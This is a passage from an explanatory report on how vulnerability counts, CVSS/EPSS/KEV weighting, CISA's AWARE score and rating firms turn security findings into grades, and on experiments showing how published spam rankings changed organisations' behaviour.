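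### The catalogue doubles in a year

The number of CVEs had been growing for years, but it jumped in 2026. CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the catalogue, counts 48,150 for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November according to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, while CVE.ICU's count was 97,664 the next morning. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had expected about 66,000 for the whole year. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) puts the October total at nearly 17,500, about four times that of October 2025.

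Some of the increase in counted vulnerabilities comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old records, which inflates the totals. Dips in the published numbers are often due to illness or holidays among the people who process the records.

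Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoided much of this noise by counting only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 established organisations such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April. Bookkeeping is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, though Epoch AI adds that greater interest in finding bugs may account for part of it.

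### The National Vulnerability Database falls behind

A new CVE record often lacks details that scanners and scorecards need, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. For years NIST's analysts tried to add these details to every entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a process they call enrichment.

In February 2024 the contract for the analysts lapsed, and the work almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the flaws that CISA had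 confirmed attackers were using.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability entry. It now concentrates on the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm and lists the rest as lowest priority (NIST, 2026). It moved the backlog of entries published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has provided one.

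These changes can affect a scorecard because a scanner that matches installed software against the database's product lists won't report a flaw whose list is missing. A shortage of analysts at a government office can therefore lower an organisation's count. Tenable, a large scanner maker, says it doesn't rely on the database for its checks or scores, so its customers may not notice a difference.

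The weights may also change, because more of them now come from vendors, who have a reason to rate their own flaws as less severe. It is unclear how much less accurate this makes the scores, because severity scoring was never very consistent. When the inspector general's staff scored flaws independently, they agreed only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and that someone double-checks every score, so trained analysts would probably agree more often.

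### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it said could find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them on its own. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to about 50 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the company and its partners soon claimed to have found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

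Firefox provides a near-experiment on the detection rate. Mozilla's engineers used the new model to find and fix 271 bugs for version 150 of the browser. According to AI Beat (2026), a small blog, that was more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in version 148, although the code had changed little in between. In the formula, D stayed about the same and r rose perhaps tenfold. The engineers' own software for running the model may account for some of the increase.

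Not everyone accepts Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the claims with Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and the ledger listed 2,736, of which 202 were fixed and 247 were withdrawn or duplicates. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has an interest in the subject.

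Garrity suspects from this that the share of genuine flaws is below the 91% that Anthropic claims. The comparison is weak evidence, because someone can withdraw a bad report in minutes while a fix may take weeks, and about three-quarters of the listed findings were with the software's maintainers and not yet confirmed as fixed. His severity figures are more informative. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but with a gap that wide, any score that weights flaws by severity would differ greatly depending on whose ratings it used.

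Josh Bressers, VulnCheck's head of coordinated disclosure, attributes most of the 2026 surge to AI-assisted searching. Yet by 9 November VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found just 1,061 credited to AI of any kind in the first half of the year. AI could still account for most of the surge if most finders don't mention their tools, but Bressers's claim is an expert estimate rather than a count.

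### Better discovery or worse software

If software had become twice as dangerous in 2026, attackers should have had about twice as many useful flaws to exploit, but the evidence for this is mixed. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. Both increases are well short of the doubling in CVEs. VulnCheck, which keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws, finds that attackers use a steady 1.4% of CVEs, which would mean that exploited flaws have roughly doubled too.

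The extra CVEs most likely come mainly from better discovery, though attackers are probably also getting better at using what becomes public. In November, Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws, only one of which was already under attack, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft averaged around 100 fixes a month in 2025. Many of the newly found flaws are old. The head of Microsoft's AI unit says its models find flaws that people had missed for decades. These flaws were in customers' computers even in years when the customers' scores looked good.

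A scorecard cannot distinguish between a new flaw and a newly discovered one. The number of unfixed flaws on an organisation's machines settles at roughly

open flaws = new flaws per month × average months to fix each

A hypothetical company that faces 40 new relevant CVEs a month and takes a month and a half to fix each one will have about 60 open at any time. If the number rises to 100 a month and the company still fixes each one in a month and a half, it will have about 150 open. Its grade will fall even though neither its software nor its speed at fixing vulnerabilities has got worse.

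The lower grade would be partly right, however. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, so the flaw becomes more dangerous on any machine without the fix. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Keeping flaws secret wouldn't solve this, because attackers could find them independently. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently.

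### Dangers without a CVE number

An employee who copies a customer database before leaving for a competitor doesn't need a software flaw, because the company gave him access. Neither does someone with a stolen password, who can log in as the account's owner. Edwards and colleagues mention the breach at the retailer Target, where attackers stole a supplier's login details, got into the network and exposed the card data of about 40 million customers. The attackers could still have got in this way if Target had patched every catalogued flaw.

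Scorecards also miss undiscovered flaws and many flaws in software that only one organisation uses. The second group may be growing because AI assistants now write small throwaway programs on demand. Help Net Security warns that these programs often have flaws that never reach any public database.

A count also doesn't measure what happens after a break-in. A company with the same list of flaws as Equifax could have caught the intruders on the first day instead of after 76 days.

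### Counting what the scan missed

The simplest remedy is to give each unscanned machine a penalty score. Suppose an organisation has 100 machines and scans 80, which average 10 points each. If the other 20 count as zero, the overall average is 8, and the organisation gains by scanning less. If they count as 10, it gains by skipping scans only if it skips its worst machines. If they count as 25, the average is 13, and scanning them would lower it unless they turned out to average 25 or more. The penalty has to be higher than the score a scan would probably produce, and State's 5 points for a missed scan were often too low. Even a high penalty can't cover machines that nobody knows exist. Finding those requires comparing the inventory with other records, such as purchase orders and the network's log of connected devices.

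A scorecard can also show its coverage beside the score, as in "8 points per machine, from 80 of 100 machines, all scanned this week." This takes up little more room than a letter grade, and readers can see that they shouldn't compare the score with one based on half a network. Coverage is harder to state for outside ratings because the rating firm doesn't know how many machines a company has, but the firm could at least publish the list of addresses it used.

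Analysts can estimate the detection rate from two independent scans, using a method biologists use to count fish. If one scanner finds 300 flaws, another finds 240, and 180 appear on both lists, then the first caught 180 of the second's 240, or 75%. Its 300 flaws would therefore be about 75% of a true total of 400. The method assumes that the two scanners' misses are unrelated. If both rely on the same catalogue, they will miss the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too low.

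A scorer can separate an organisation's performance from the growth of the catalogue by checking for a fixed list of flaws, much as a price index tracks a fixed basket of goods. Each month it could check only for flaws published before 1 January, so that flaws published later would not raise the score. Such a list soon becomes outdated and omits new flaws that attackers may be rushing to use, so it can only supplement a current count.

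SecurityScorecard argues that an organisation's behaviour is more meaningful than its number of issues. One of its examples is how many releases behind an organisation's web browsers are, which shows how quickly it installs updates. This measure is less sensitive to how many bugs Google happened to find that month, but it still covers only the machines that someone can see.

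## How counts become a score and a grade

After counting the flaws, the designer of a scorecard decides how much weight each flaw gets, whether that weight grows as the flaw gets older, what to divide the total by, and where to set the boundaries between grades. Two designers who start from the same list of flaws can rank the same organisations in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

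The main US government example is AWARE, short for Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration, the Department of Homeland Security's score for federal agencies. It uses data from Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a programme that gives civilian agencies scanning tools and collects the results on a central dashboard. In Defense One's *Agencies Will Soon Have a Cyber Hygiene Score* (2018), the programme's manager, Kevin Cox, compared AWARE to a credit score in reverse, because a higher number is worse. CISA, which runs CDM, gives the formula for a single defect in a fact sheet:

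AWARE score = scaled CVSS base × age × weight × tolerance

### Inside a CVSS score

CVSS version 3 builds a base score from eight questions about a flaw, and each possible answer has a fixed number. When the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the published formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a))

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

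V depends on where the attacker has to be, K on how complex the attack is, P on what access the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 when the loss is high. The Struts flaw has the most severe value for every variable in these formulas. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, its impact is 5.87, and the sum rounds up to 9.8.

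If the attacker had to touch the machine to use the flaw, V would drop from 0.85 to 0.2 and exploitability from 3.89 to 0.91, but the score would fall only to 6.8. Nobody could have used such a flaw to rob Equifax from a distance, yet it would keep more than two-thirds of its points because CVSS adds its two parts. Risk is a product, so a tiny likelihood makes the risk tiny.

Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, not how likely it is. Many easy attacks never happen because few people use the software or because attackers have better options. The usual objection to basing scorecards on CVSS is that it rates severity, which is at most half of risk.

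### Adding up ranks

Critics also object to adding CVSS values together. They argue that the values are ranks, like finishing positions in a race, which show who came first but not by how much, so their sum has no clear meaning.

Suppose one organisation has a single flaw rated 9.8 and another has two rated 5.5. Adding the scores gives 9.8 and 11, so the second organisation looks worse. Under iPost's rule of cubing each score and dividing by 100, the totals are 9.4 and 3.3, so the first looks much worse. Both scales put individual flaws in the same order, but they rank the organisations differently because the distances between flaws differ, and CVSS scores don't show which distances are right.

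Defenders seem right that every total needs some scale and that counting each flaw as 1 is a worse one, but this doesn't justify any particular choice. A designer can at least score the same findings on several reasonable scales. If the organisations stay in the same order, the objection matters little in practice. If the order changes, the grades depend on an untested assumption.

AWARE changes the CVSS base too. According to the fact sheet, CISA applies "logarithmic scaling to prioritize the worst problems first", but the sheet doesn't give the function. An ordinary logarithm would shrink the gap between high and low scores. A CVSS score of 10 is 3.3 times a score of 3, but its logarithm is only 2.1 times as large. CISA presumably means something like the earthquake scale, where each step up is a multiplication. If the weight doubled with every CVSS point, a 10 would count for 128 times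 as much as a 3. In Federal News Network's *Are agencies making the grade on cyber hygiene?*, Cox confirmed that a 10 gets a much higher weight than a 3, but not how much higher.

The formula's weight term has two parts, which add some of what CVSS leaves out. One gives a flaw more weight when intelligence suggests a heightened threat, and the other does so when the flaw is on a machine in a system rated "high" for impact under a federal standard. These are rough versions of likelihood and impact, and they could help with a case like Alder and Birch. But Alder has fifty flaws to Birch's one, so Birch's flaw would need more than fifty times the weight of each of Alder's to reverse the order.

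### Estimating who will be attacked

FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) describes an EPSS score as the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, based on real-world signals. The score changes as those signals change, while a CVSS base score normally stays the same.

Probabilities can be added, unlike ranks. Two hundred flaws, each with a 0.1% probability of being exploited in the next month, give an expected 0.2 exploited flaws, while a single flaw at 60% gives 0.6. In a plain CVSS total, the two hundred would far outweigh the one. But EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw somewhere, not on a particular machine. The 0.6 is therefore not an expected number of break-ins, and a flaw would have the same EPSS score on Alder's isolated machines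 as on Birch's exposed server.

CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), started in 2021, is based on past attacks and doesn't forecast future ones. Mell and Spring proposed Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities to fill the gap between KEV and EPSS. Their metric combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already used it. If a flaw had a 5% score in each of twelve successive 30-day periods, and the periods were independent, the chance that someone exploited it at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A flaw that never looked urgent could therefore still have a nearly even chance of having been exploited.

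Three hypothetical flaws show how much the choice of method matters. The first is in an internal database, the second in a public web server, and the third in a VPN gateway, the device through which employees connect from home.

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 9.8 | 0.3% | No |
| Web server | 7.5 | 60% | No |
| VPN gateway | 6.5 | 20% | Yes |

CVSS ranks the database first and the VPN gateway last. EPSS ranks the web server first and the database last. KEV lists only the VPN gateway, which puts it ahead of the other two. The gateway can be in KEV and have an EPSS estimate of only 20%, because attacks may have become less common since CISA listed it. An administrator who relied on KEV alone would leave the web server until somebody had been attacked through it, which, by the EPSS estimate, will probably happen within a month. Using both KEV and EPSS, she would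 fix the gateway and the web server now and patch the database on the regular schedule.

### Four questions instead of a sum

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix each flaw without calculating a score. The deadline depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control.

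The strictest deadlines reported by Cybersecurity Dive apply from 7 December 2026. If a flaw is in KEV and the machine is exposed, an agency has three days to fix it when attackers can automate the attack or gain total control, and two weeks otherwise. If total control is possible, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Other combinations have longer deadlines, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. The flaw in the invented VPN gateway has a three-day deadline if attackers can automate the attack, even though its CVSS score is the lowest of the three.

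Four questions with two answers each give sixteen combinations, and CISA can assign a deadline to each without calculating how much worse one is than another. This avoids the problem of adding ranks. The deadline also depends on the machine that has the flaw. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. The disadvantage for a scorecard is that the method ranks flaws, not agencies. An agency's grade could be the share of its flaws that it fixes on time, but CISA would then have to decide whether missing a three-day deadline is worse than missing a longer one, and by how much.

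According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that the method put only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency in the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is weak evidence about the whole government, but if others are similar, most of the vulnerabilities in a plain count are ones that CISA would let agencies leave until the next upgrade.

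Flaws can take a long time to fix even when the list is short. CISA officials cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days. These figures cover more than federal agencies, and partly fixed flaws may leave few machines exposed. Still, most organisations take far longer than three days to fix a flaw completely.

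The four answers can also be wrong or late. In Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, and that organisations may find it hard to verify whether an attack can be automated. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for government use, sensibly handles the second problem by requiring providers to assume an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. The directive also concentrates on machines at the edge of the network. Help Net Security reports that CISA chose this focus because intruders inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak settings instead of product flaws.

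### Older flaws count double

AWARE's age factor starts from the day a CVE is published and doubles the score in 90 days. With the unpublished scaling left out and the other terms set to 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 scores 9.8 on day 0 and 19.6 on day 90.

The tolerance term keeps a flaw out of the agency's federal score during a grace period, which begins when the flaw first appears on the agency's dashboard. CISA doesn't give the period's length in the fact sheet. If it were 30 days, the flaw appeared on the day its CVE was published, and the age factor rose evenly, the flaw would add nothing for 30 days and then enter the score at 13.1. Because age is measured from the CVE's publication, a flaw can also age before its grace period begins. If a scanner first reaches a machine 90 days after publication, the agency still gets its full grace period, but the flaw then enters at more than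 double its base value.

CISA gives only that one point on the age curve, and the scores of old flaws depend heavily on the rest of it. The factor reaches 5 after 360 days if it rises evenly, but 16 if it doubles every 90 days. With an even rise and no scaling of the CVSS base, a year-old flaw rated 5.0 would score about 25, well above a new one rated 9.8. Scaling the base steeply would reduce this effect. Under iPost's cubing rule, for instance, the old flaw would score 6.3 and the new one 9.4.

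There are two reasons to make old flaws count for more. Attackers have had longer to write exploits for them, and an agency that leaves a flaw open for months is probably slow in general. The second reason is the stronger one, because most flaws never attract an attack at any age. Ageing makes the score more sensitive to slowness than a plain count. Assume that n new flaws of equal base value b arrive each month, that the agency fixes each one after T months, and that the age factor rises evenly with no grace period. The points open at any time are then:

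n × b × (T + T² / 6)

With 40 new flaws a month, leaving each flaw open for three months instead of a month and a half doubles the number of open flaws, from 60 to 120, and multiplies the points by 2.4, from 75b to 180b. But the formula is still proportional to n, so ageing does not protect an agency's score when the catalogue grows.

The age factor also does little to flag emergencies, and only the threat weight can make a new flaw stand out. If the age factor rises evenly, it is only 1.03 after three days, and the grace period may reduce the flaw's effect to nothing at that stage anyway. An agency that patches in two days therefore gets almost no advantage in AWARE over one that takes a week, although CISA now treats that difference as critical for the worst flaws.

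### AWARE after its first version

MeriTalk reports that Cox called version 1.0 a "blunt instrument" when the programme was scoring 35 agencies, and that he admitted nobody yet knew what a good score was. The department kept the scores private, partly so that attackers could not use them, and gave each agency the federal average for comparison.

The original plan for AWARE covered known flaws and about 30 security settings, most of them pass-or-fail. The version in the fact sheet also scores unauthorised hardware, meaning devices on the network that nobody has assigned to an owner. This is a useful addition, since probably nobody patches a machine without an owner. CISA taught AWARE in a training course for ES-2, a later version of the agency dashboard.

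It is unclear whether agencies still use the score in 2026. In September 2025, CISA's *Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration (AWARE)* still described it in the present tense as CDM's scoring method and listed scores for individual systems as a future step, which Cox was already planning in 2018. However, CISA had moved an older page about the score to an archive of outdated material. CDM continues, and the 2026 directive requires agencies to report their progress through its dashboard. In GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), 22 of 23 agencies said CDM helped reduce their exposure, but officials from seven said data errors were hindering automated reporting. Those errors would also affect any score built on the dashboard.

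### Three denominators, three rankings

AWARE divides an agency's total by its number of endpoints, which are computers and other devices on its network. Two other choices are common: to leave the total undivided, which gives one figure per organisation, or to compare each organisation with others of its size. In the last case the scorer usually calculates a z-score:

z = (organisation's points − average for its size) / standard deviation for its size

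The standard deviation measures how widely organisations of that size differ. A z-score of 1 means an organisation is one standard deviation worse than the average of its peers, and a negative score means it is better than average.

Hazel is an invented clinic, Larch an invented manufacturer and Rowan an invented bank. This example assumes that organisations of Hazel's size average 200 points with a standard deviation of 100, those of Larch's size average 1,200 with a standard deviation of 400, and those of Rowan's size average 6,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000.

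| | Hazel | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Points per organisation | 300 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Points per host | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Against peers (z) | +1 | +2 | −1 |

Rowan is the worst on total points and the best on points per host, and Hazel is the reverse. Larch is the worst when compared with its peers. All three methods use the same findings, but each ranks a different organisation last.

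The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. An insurer that pays for any break-in should care about the total. If every point carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be about 39% for Rowan, 18% for Larch and 3% for Hazel. Someone judging how well the staff maintain an average machine should look at points per host. The comparison with peers is best for judging management, because it allows for how hard it is to run a network of a given size, but it can make an organisation look good when its peers are all careless.

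### How rating firms choose weights

SecurityScorecard uses the peer comparison and takes its weights from data on breaches. Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, explains that the firm makes more than 200 types of measurement, including checks for outdated browsers and weak encryption. For each type, it uses the 12 million organisations it scores to work out how many findings are normal for an organisation with a given number of internet addresses, then calculates a z-score.

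To set the weights, the firm compared 16,583 cases of breached organisations from 2019 to mid-2023 with an equal number of organisations that had no breaches and the same spread of sizes. Types of finding that were more strongly correlated with breaches got more weight. The firm adds up the weighted z-scores and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. It still shows companies separate scores for ten areas, such as patching and network security, but no longer uses them to calculate the total.

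The strongest correlations were with old or weak versions of the encryption that protects internet traffic. Outdated browsers and operating systems also ranked high. Sohval, a vice president at the firm, compares these findings to speeding tickets, which insurers use to set premiums even though a given ticket may be unrelated to a later crash. The weights therefore measure how well a finding identifies careless organisations, while AWARE is meant to measure how dangerous the flaw is.

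This matters to anyone who uses the score to decide what to repair first. Suppose weak encryption has a weight of 0.3 and exposed critical flaws a weight of 0.1. A company that is one standard deviation worse than its peers on encryption then loses three times as many points as one that is equally far behind on critical flaws. That may be correct for an insurer comparing the two companies, but it could badly mislead an administrator choosing the day's repairs, because an attacker might use the critical flaw to break in within hours.

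BitSight groups its evidence into broad categories, including signs of infected machines and how carefully a company configures its systems. Its formula is secret, so a company cannot reproduce the calculation and has to rely on BitSight's account of what matters.

### Where one letter ends

A letter grade throws away most of the score. The *Federal Cybersecurity Progress Report*, a US government scorecard based on agencies' security practices, sorts composite scores into bands of 90–100, 80–89, 70–79, 60–69 and below 59. An agency with 80 and one with 89 are in the same band, while agencies with 89 and 90 are in different ones. The bands hide a gap of nine points and display a gap of one. (A score of exactly 59 has no band at all.)

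Small measurement errors matter most when a score is near a grade boundary. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, an agency whose true score is 89 has a 31% chance of scoring 90 or more. An agency whose true score is 85 has only about a 1% chance of getting the wrong grade. Publishing the score beside the letter grade takes no extra work and lets readers see how close an agency is to a boundary.

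In one version of the report, two agencies were in the top band, eleven in the second, ten in the third and none lower. The bands have absolute cut-offs, which any agency can meet regardless of how the others score. A curve that divided the same 23 agencies into five nearly equal groups would put four or five in the bottom group, although none scored below 70.

Absolute cut-offs show whether everyone is improving, but they go out of date. A limit on flaws per host that was demanding in 2024 could be nearly impossible to meet after the surge in new CVEs in 2026. Grading on a curve adjusts automatically, because the surge raises everybody's count, but it hides progress that everyone makes together, so all the grades would stay the same if every agency halved its flaws.

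It isn't always obvious whether a grade is absolute or relative. SecurityScorecard's grades are partly relative, because it bases scores on comparisons with organisations of similar size. They look absolute because the scores run from 0 to 100 and convert to letters from A to F. If a company's peers all updated their browsers and SecurityScorecard recalculated its averages, the company could lose a grade even if nothing had changed on its own machines.

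## How organisations respond to being graded

An organisation's staff can learn from a grade that they have a problem they hadn't noticed, or that similar organisations are doing better. A public grade can also worry customers, and any grade can give a senior manager a reason to ask why nobody has fixed the problem. Several of these effects may occur at once, but they differ in who has to see the grade and which organisations can be expected to improve most.

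| Channel | Who has to see the grade | Who should improve most |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The staff who can make the repair | Organisations that didn't know about the problem and can fix it cheaply |
| Comparison with peers | Staff or managers, who also need the grades of others | Organisations ranked below their peers (those ranked above may relax) |
| Reputation and sales | Customers, workers, voters or reporters | Organisations that bad publicity would hurt most |
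| Pressure from managers | Someone with authority over the staff | Offices whose managers control budgets and careers |

The State Department's private grades used several of these channels at once, so its 90% fall in points can't show which ones mattered. An experiment can separate some of them by varying who sees the grade. A public report should work better than a private one if reputation matters, but no better if only attention does.

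### The ten worst spammers in each country

The most direct tests of how organisations respond to being graded on computer security use spam. Infected computers send most of the world's spam without their owners' knowledge, so a network that sends a lot of it probably has intruders. Researchers can measure this from outside the network by counting the spam that reaches decoy mailboxes. The organisation whose machines send the spam suffers little of the harm, so it has little reason to act on its own.

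*Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) describes SpamRankings.net, a website the researchers launched in May 2011. Each month it named the ten networks that sent the most spam in the United States, and soon also in Canada, Belgium and Turkey. The researchers matched these countries by population and spam volume with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran, where they collected the same data but published nothing. After adjusting for each network's earlier spam and number of internet addresses, they estimated from a sample of 1,718 networks that the rankings cut spam by about 16%. The networks that improved most were those that had sent the most spam before the rankings began.

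The chief security officer of a medical centre described how his organisation had responded. The first time it came top of the list, his staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of spam messages, and they asked her to change her password. The spam stopped immediately. The next month they found a second user who had given away her login details, and she changed her password too. He said the listing gave them an extra push to "stay clean". This case fits two channels, because the ranking drew attention to an easy fix and also threatened the centre's reputation.

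The 16% figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers didn't assign countries at random. They chose countries where they expected to attract publicity. From the start, networks in the ranked countries sent about half as much spam on average as those in the comparison countries, and had more than five times as many addresses. Spam was also falling everywhere in 2011, when Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, the largest botnet on record.

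Average spam per country fell by 55% in the ranked group and 46% in the unranked group. The largest fall, 71%, was in the Netherlands, which was unranked. Without the pair of Turkey and Iran, the figures would be 58% and 55%. The ranked country did better in three of the four pairs, but if the website had no effect and each pair were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur 31% of the time. The effect is statistically significant in the researchers' model, which uses more information, including data on each network. But a second version of the model, which uses the logarithm of spam volume, implies a reduction of about 94%. A website is very unlikely to have caused such a large reduction, so this estimate probably reflects differences that existed before the rankings.

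Tang and Whinston (2020) later analysed the same project in *Does reputational sanctions deter negligence in information security management?*, comparing the organisations that the website named with the others in the same countries. Both groups reduced their spam, but the named organisations reduced it more. Tang and Whinston attribute the improvement mainly to greater awareness of security among the unnamed organisations and mainly to concern for reputation among the named ones.

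Organisations also showed some sign of comparing themselves with peers. Tang and colleagues found that the more spam a country's top offender sent, the less the others improved. An organisation may feel less pressure when its record looks respectable next to the worst offender's. A scorecard that shows only the worst performers could therefore reassure everyone else.

### Private emails and public web pages

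*Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 7,919 US organisations to three matched groups to compare the effects of private and public reports. The first group received nothing. Each organisation in the second received emails at the end of January and March 2014 with its spam volume, its rank in its industry and the addresses that were sending spam. The third group received the same information, but the emails added that anyone could look up the results on a public website. The researchers compared average spam in the six months before and after the experiment began.

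Across all organisations, neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect. About 40% of the observations included a period with no spam, so many organisations had nothing to reduce. Among the quarter that had sent the most, those with public reports sent about 25% less than the control group, with a wide margin of error (about 4% to 41%). The paper's text says they sent "only about 30%" of the control group's volume, but this doesn't match its coefficient. *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, an account by Brooks from the University of Texas, reports a reduction of a third and no effect from private reports.

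The second claim is stronger than the data support. Among the same heavy spammers, the estimate for private reports is a 7% reduction, with a margin of error that runs from a 26% reduction to a 17% increase. That range includes the estimate for public reports. Private reports also did better in February and April, the months just after the emails, when they cut spam by roughly 13% to 16% in the models that adjust for industry, compared with about 26% to 28% for public reports. Private reports probably had a modest effect that soon faded, and publicity probably added something, but how much is uncertain. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the experiment with machine-learning methods and also found that publicity had a significant effect on large spammers.

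It is less clear why publicity helped. The website had only 2,370 unique visitors, and 79% of them came through direct links, which He and colleagues take to be the ones in their own emails, so very few customers can have seen the rankings. If companies feared losing customers to competitors, those in competitive industries should also have responded most, but just after the emails the effects were larger in industries dominated by a few big companies. The researchers suggest that such companies have more money to spend on security. Managers may have worried about their company's reputation simply because somebody might look at the rankings.

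In the groups that received reports, organisations in the same industry also had more similar spam levels. The researchers interpret this as peer influence, and the random assignment makes that interpretation more plausible. But the reports contained a ranking and a list of machines to repair. If several organisations in an industry repaired their machines, their spam levels would become more alike even if none of them cared about its rank. To distinguish peer influence from the effect of the list, an experiment would have to send some organisations the list without the ranking.

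### Fading attention in Asia

A similar experiment in Asia tested whether the response lasts. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues studied 1,262 firms in six countries and regions, including mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Half of the firms received reports by email in July, September and November 2017 and had their results posted on a public website. Relative to the control group, spam fell by about 13% on one of the two lists used to measure it, but didn't fall significantly on the other, much smaller list.

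The first two emails reduced spam by about 15% and 16%, and both effects were statistically significant. The third had a smaller effect that could easily have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that firms stopped paying attention after a few months. Only about 41.5% of the firms that received the emails opened them. If the whole effect came from those firms, they cut their spam by about 28%, so getting people to read a report may matter as much as what it contains.

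The reports also counted phishing websites, which imitate a bank or other trusted company to steal passwords. The experiment didn't reduce the number of these sites that firms hosted overall, but it did produce a marginally significant reduction among firms outside the hosting and internet access businesses. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that web hosting companies have little reason to take the sites down, since the people who run them are paying customers and the victims are strangers. The test is weak, because fewer than one firm in ten had any phishing sites to remove, but it suggests that a grade has less effect when the repair would cost the graded firm revenue.

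None of these experiments measured breaches. Resetting a stolen password removes one way for an attacker to get in, so less spam probably means somewhat less danger, but an organisation can reset passwords without fixing any of its other flaws.

### Polluters and unsafe workplaces

Companies also receive grades on pollution, and researchers have long records of how much they release. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined environmental ratings that guide investors towards "socially responsible" companies. Some firms received their first rating because a major agency had expanded its coverage, which had little to do with any change in the firms' behaviour. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able*, covered more than 650 US firms. Those that received poor ratings improved their environmental performance more than other firms did, especially if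 they had cheap ways to improve.

In security too, a bad grade is more likely to get a company to make an inexpensive fix, such as installing a missing patch, than to replace an old system that its whole business depends on, even if the old system is the greater danger. Part of the improvement may also have come from the way poor performers are selected, since a firm that earned a bad rating in an unusually bad year would tend to look better later without doing anything.

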